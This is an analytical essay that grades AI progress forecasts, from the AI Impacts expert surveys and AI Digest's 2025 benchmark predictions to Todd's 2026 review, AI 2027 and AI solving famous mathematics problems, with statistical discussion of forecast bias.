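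In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), Alexander graded the 2016 forecasts separately. He found that the researchers had been too early on six tasks and too late on six, and called their accuracy "mind-boggling". But his opinion of the researchers fell sharply when he graded the 2022 survey, which asked mostly different people about the same tasks. AI had achieved nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted, and none later.

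That count of nine to zero is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it appears, because even perfect forecasters would have received a lopsided score. Alexander published his grades in 2023, and the earliest median date for any task in the 2022 survey was 2024. Any task that AI had already done therefore had to count as early, and no task could yet count as late.

The probabilities are more informative. For eight of the nine tasks, respondents had given less than a 10% chance that AI would do them so soon. Even if all 32 tasks had a 10% chance, we would expect only about three to happen. Eight is far more than that, but the misses weren't independent, because ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, accounted for five of them. The respondents' median forecasts for those five tasks had ranged from four to ten years.

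AI had already done three of the nine tasks. The program Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to reach that level in 2027. Respondents might have assumed that nobody would ask about something that had already happened, and so thought the question meant something harder. Alexander considered this explanation but pointed out that the researchers were just as wrong about the five tasks that ChatGPT later did, which AI had not yet done when the survey went out.

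Levermore thought the 2016 results should make people trust researchers' forecasts slightly more. Alexander suspects that the forecasts' apparent success was partly luck. He thinks many respondents give a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. If AI does a task in 2022 or 2023, a forecast of "six years" made in 2016 will look very accurate, but the same answer given in 2022 will look badly wrong.

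The typical median moved three years later between the two surveys. It would have stayed the same if respondents had been naming fixed dates, and moved six years later if they had been repeating a fixed number of years. Repeating the same number of years would make researchers too bearish whenever a task is closer than it sounds, even if they were right a few years before. Some dates moved earlier, though. The date for AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, moved from 2051 to 2027, and the date for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037.

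## Scoring forecasts made since late 2024

Most forecasts made since late 2024 that have already resolved were too bearish, both about what AI could do and how much AI companies would earn. Some missed narrowly and others by decades. A group of enthusiasts predicted 2025's benchmark scores quite well, but hardly anyone expected AI to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics by 2026. Nobody can yet score the dates people gave for AGI or HLMI, so only forecasts of lesser milestones can help judge the two camps.

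### The AI Digest survey

The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey made forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their medians with what happened.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
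| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that AI starts with and 1 is the level of human experts.

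The respondents expected scores to rise steeply on every benchmark, and they did. Their least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, partly because many of them thought a high hacking score would bring unwelcome scrutiny and expected companies not to publish one.

The forecasters were too bullish on SWE-bench Verified. Between them, the many models Epoch AI has run on it have solved 87% of the problems. The median forecast was that a single system would solve slightly more than that.

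The FrontierMath forecast was almost identical to the outcome, but this is less impressive than it looks because the forecast combined predictions that erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3's high score while the survey was open. The median forecast before the announcement was far too low, and the median after it was somewhat too high.

Epoch AI also split the respondents by their timelines. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups scored about the same. The short-timeline group averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks and the other group +0.059, where higher is better. That gap is small compared with the range of individual scores, which ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good at forecasting, a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time.

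The table suggests why higher forecasts didn't help. They would have been more accurate on Cybench and OSWorld but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench and FrontierMath, the median forecast was so close to the actual result that anyone well above it was less accurate.

This survey is the most direct test so far of people with short and long timelines, because both groups answered the same questions in the same weeks. But nearly all the respondents had shorter timelines than the median AI researcher, so the survey compares very bullish people with fairly bullish ones and shows little about forecasters like Ege Erdil.

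### Why four low forecasts out of five prove little

Four of the five benchmark medians were too low, but this is only weak evidence of a bearish bias. If each outcome independently had an even chance of landing above the median forecast, at least four of the five medians would be too low about 19% of the time. Of the 32 equally likely patterns, one has all five outcomes above the median and five have exactly four, for a total of 6 in 32.

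Two of the four low forecasts were also close to the actual results. The FrontierMath forecast was too low by 0.7 percentage points. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which may not have been the best model at them. Excluding these two benchmarks leaves two forecasts that were too low and one that was too high.

As in the 2022 tournament, the outcomes aren't independent, because the same models set the records on several benchmarks. For example, o3 set a record on FrontierMath and also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. Epoch AI notes that scores on all five benchmarks are quite closely correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability.

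Lopsided results are more common when forecast errors are correlated. If the errors follow a bell curve and any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, every count from zero to five of forecasts that are too low is equally likely, so the chance of four or more is one in three. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all five forecasts would miss in the same direction, with a one-in-two chance that all were too low.

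With a correlation of 0.5, the five benchmarks measure a group's average bias only as well as about 1.7 independent benchmarks would (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). A sixth benchmark from 2025 would barely help, since it would depend on the same year's models. The survey is good evidence that these respondents had no large bias about benchmarks in 2025, but it can't reveal a small one or show that they will be right in a year of slower progress.

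### Revenue and risk

The respondents' revenue forecast was much less accurate than their benchmark forecasts. The three companies' revenue was almost twice what the median respondent expected. Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 80% of these ranges contained it on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue.

Part of the error came from the survey's outdated figure for current revenue, $4.7 billion, which used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. The true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point and removed roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

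Respondents were also too bearish about risk ratings. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be in several areas, and the survey asked whether three ratings that the company still uses would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Many doubted that AI could meaningfully help people with basic training create a threat of that last kind. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But three questions are very few, and OpenAI decides its own ratings, so respondents had to predict the company's judgment as well as its models.

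### Todd's review of recent forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of falling for hype. In October 2026 he reviewed his own and other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. He also judged that the predictions of AI company heads had been slightly too early.

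Many of his examples come from LEAP, which he joined in August 2025. The table combines them with the panel's published medians.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) score at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above each group's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
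| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most expected 4% | 5.7% |

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about FrontierMath. Only 23% of the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* had a median forecast of at least 90% for 2030, but AI passed that score more than three years early. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted 32% for the end of 2026, but AI had already beaten that score by the end of 2025.

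AI Digest's respondents had done much better on the same benchmark. In the winter of 2024–25 they predicted 40% for the end of 2025, a higher score than Todd predicted in August 2025 for a year later. Some of this difference may be due to measurement, since AI Digest's respondents saw OpenAI's own figure of about 25% for o3, whereas Epoch AI's highest measurement of the same model was 18.7%. Still, these self-selected enthusiasts were more accurate on this question than Todd, who was a prominent member of a carefully recruited panel and more bullish than most of his colleagues.

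The time-horizon forecasts were closer. When the Forecasting Research Institute closed its spring 2026 survey, AI's time horizon had just passed the public's forecast for the end of the year, but not the other two groups' forecasts. Todd had predicted six hours by then, and in October he thought that was on track. If he is right, all three groups' forecasts were too low by nearly half.

The forecast about work may have been too bullish, although Todd counts it as too slow. The panelists were told that AI assisted 2% of working hours in late 2024, so their answer of 4% implied that the share would double in about a year. The 2% estimate was later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is measured in the same way, the share grew by about 40% instead of doubling. The panelists' forecast of the level was too low because the figure they started from was too low.

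The table supports Todd's ranking of the groups only in part. The public was behind the experts on FrontierMath. But superforecasters gave the highest forecast for time horizons, by a small margin, and they had been the first to expect AI to match their own forecasting record. The evidence that superforecasters are slower than experts is stronger for forecasts from 2022 than for recent ones.

The timing of the review also made it easier to find forecasts that were too low than too high, as it had when Alexander graded the 2022 survey, because nobody can prove before 2030 that a forecast for that year is too high. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. He also chose which questions to discuss and graded himself along with everyone else. But he included his own failures, and an error of more than three years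 on FrontierMath doesn't depend on which other examples he picked.

Todd gives two reasons for his slow forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also misjudged how scores rise on a hard benchmark, where he now treats going from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as going from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will reach 32% after two years, but someone who saw the first rise of two points and kept adding two every six months would predict 10%. Near the top of the scale, where a score can't keep doubling, adding the same number of points each time gives a forecast that is too high.

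### Unsolved mathematics

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. According to Todd, the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this class.

Researchers had expected to wait about 30 years for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. After 21 months, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved it. Thousands of AI agents had worked on the problem in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026).

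AI then proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20 after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day and said they had "full confidence" in it.

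The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) had been more bullish than the researchers, but still not bullish enough. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30% for 2040.

The scores of these forecasts depend on which date is used. The 60% forecast for 2040 has a squared error of 0.16, better than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would score, while the 10% forecast for 2027 has a squared error of 0.81. Both express the same belief, that the event was more likely than not to happen eventually but very unlikely to happen soon. This was the largest miss of recent years, but it doesn't show which group forecasts better, because experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

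It does separate two beliefs that often go together. Todd was bullish about benchmarks but gave only a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027, lower than the median expert's forecast. He thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Mathematicians had good reason to think so too. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* cites Terence Tao's March 2026 remark that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution seems to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields.

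A few people did expect it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made such a prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic, called his prediction "pure fantasy".

Forecasters seem to have been slow to react to strong evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said that a week before the full proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

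Some forecasts remain open because their wording is stricter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that the AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. Alpöge guided Claude's early work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof may never count. The Navier–Stokes result has a better claim to independence, but journals are slow to publish. Someone who forecast 2028 could therefore have expected AI to solve a problem in 2026.

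Bearish forecasters can fairly reply that mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check the answer. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI also does worse on open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on mathematical discovery, reports that AI had solved ten of a set of 49 open research problems by autumn 2026, five of them with human help. That is about 20%, compared with 94% on FrontierMath's problems with known answers. So Todd's gap exists, but it didn't prevent AI from solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

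### From *AI 2027* back to 2027

When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* for the AI Futures Project, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI. The group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. By November 2026, all its forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

This return isn't evidence that *AI 2027* was right. The superhuman researcher doesn't exist yet, and revising a forecast doesn't show whether it was right. If the milestone arrives in 2027, the original forecast will have been better than the 2025 revisions, and if it arrives in 2035, the 2025 revisions will have been better than the 2026 ones.

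The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by then. Todd estimates that overall progress has been 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, actual progress would have been two to five months behind the scenario in September, 17 months after publication. This is a good result for a scenario that many readers considered extreme, but it covers only those 17 months, and the boldest predictions are for later dates.

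The November forecasts rest largely on a report by METR. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated Anthropic's current rate of AI progress at about twice the historical rate and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times (about 2^0.8), which they put five months ahead of the scenario.

The number is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which the same calculation converts to a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. If the true figure were near the bottom of that range, the group would have had much less reason to be shocked.

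Lifland and colleagues checked the date with several other methods. Most gave 2027, and one that extrapolates from employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The agreement would be more reassuring if the methods were independent, but several start from the METR estimate or from Anthropic's data about its own work, so an error in what is known about one company would affect many of them.

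In August, the group's own forecasting model had given such a large speed-up almost no chance. The forecasters admit the model was wrong and haven't been able to work out why. If METR's estimate is about right, even the best-known bulls were too bearish about the next three months.

### Predictions by heads of AI companies

Several heads of AI companies have predicted advances that did not happen by the date they gave. AI Forecast Ledger's small website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), lists three. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site had settled only five of its 11 predictions by September 2026, and it focuses on the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

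Todd's verdict is kinder because he considers how late the events were. He thinks someone who assumed that anything company heads promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. A prediction that comes true a year late fails if forecasts are scored only as hits or misses, but it may still have been closer than a forecast of 2040 for the same event. But an 18-month wait is three times as long as the promised six months, and if the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, a promise of AGI in five years would mean AGI in fifteen.

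Nobody knows yet whether it applies, because the most important of these predictions aren't due. In early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within about five years, as *AI 2027* notes. Company heads have so far been too early in their forecasts for the next few months, but that is little evidence about their forecasts for 2030.

### Impressive or useful

Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive at the speed bulls predict but more useful at the speed bears predict. Epoch AI thought the AI Digest results largely supported this, with revenue as a possible exception.

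The first half of his saying has held up well and was, if anything, too cautious. In 2025, AI met the expectations of AI Digest's bullish respondents on most benchmarks, and in mathematics it far exceeded what nearly all bulls expected. It fell short mainly on SWE-bench Verified.

The second half depends on how usefulness is measured. Customers' spending on AI has grown much faster than even the bulls predicted. Three companies were earning $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, and by July 2026 just two of them were earning $100 billion. Some customers may be buying AI because they hope it will be useful later, but it would be odd for so many to keep spending more if it didn't help them.

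That growth also bears on Erdil's argument for long timelines, which assumes that revenue growth will slow sharply on the way to $20 trillion a year. He applied the argument to Nvidia, whose sales follow a different path, but the comparison is still useful. The two AI companies' revenue was at $100 billion in July and would have to grow 200 times to reach Erdil's target. That would take about three and a half years at 2025's pace of 4.8 times a year, and more than seven and a half if revenue only doubled each year. Growth showed no sign of slowing by July, though fast growth is easier while revenue is small.

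Other measures of usefulness fit the bearish view better. The share of work that AI assists seems to have grown more slowly than LEAP's panelists expected, once the faulty starting figure is corrected. Americans have also paid less attention to AI than the bulls predicted. Only about 0.6% named technology as the country's most important problem, while the median AI Digest respondent predicted 2%, and the few who predicted more than 5% often expected job losses to alarm people.

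AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment either. This does little to show which camp is right, because most forecasters in both expected it. Todd, who thought AGI might well come by 2030, also wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. A bull who expects AI to transform the economy after it can automate research and a bear who expects the change to take decades would both have predicted an ordinary economy in 2026.
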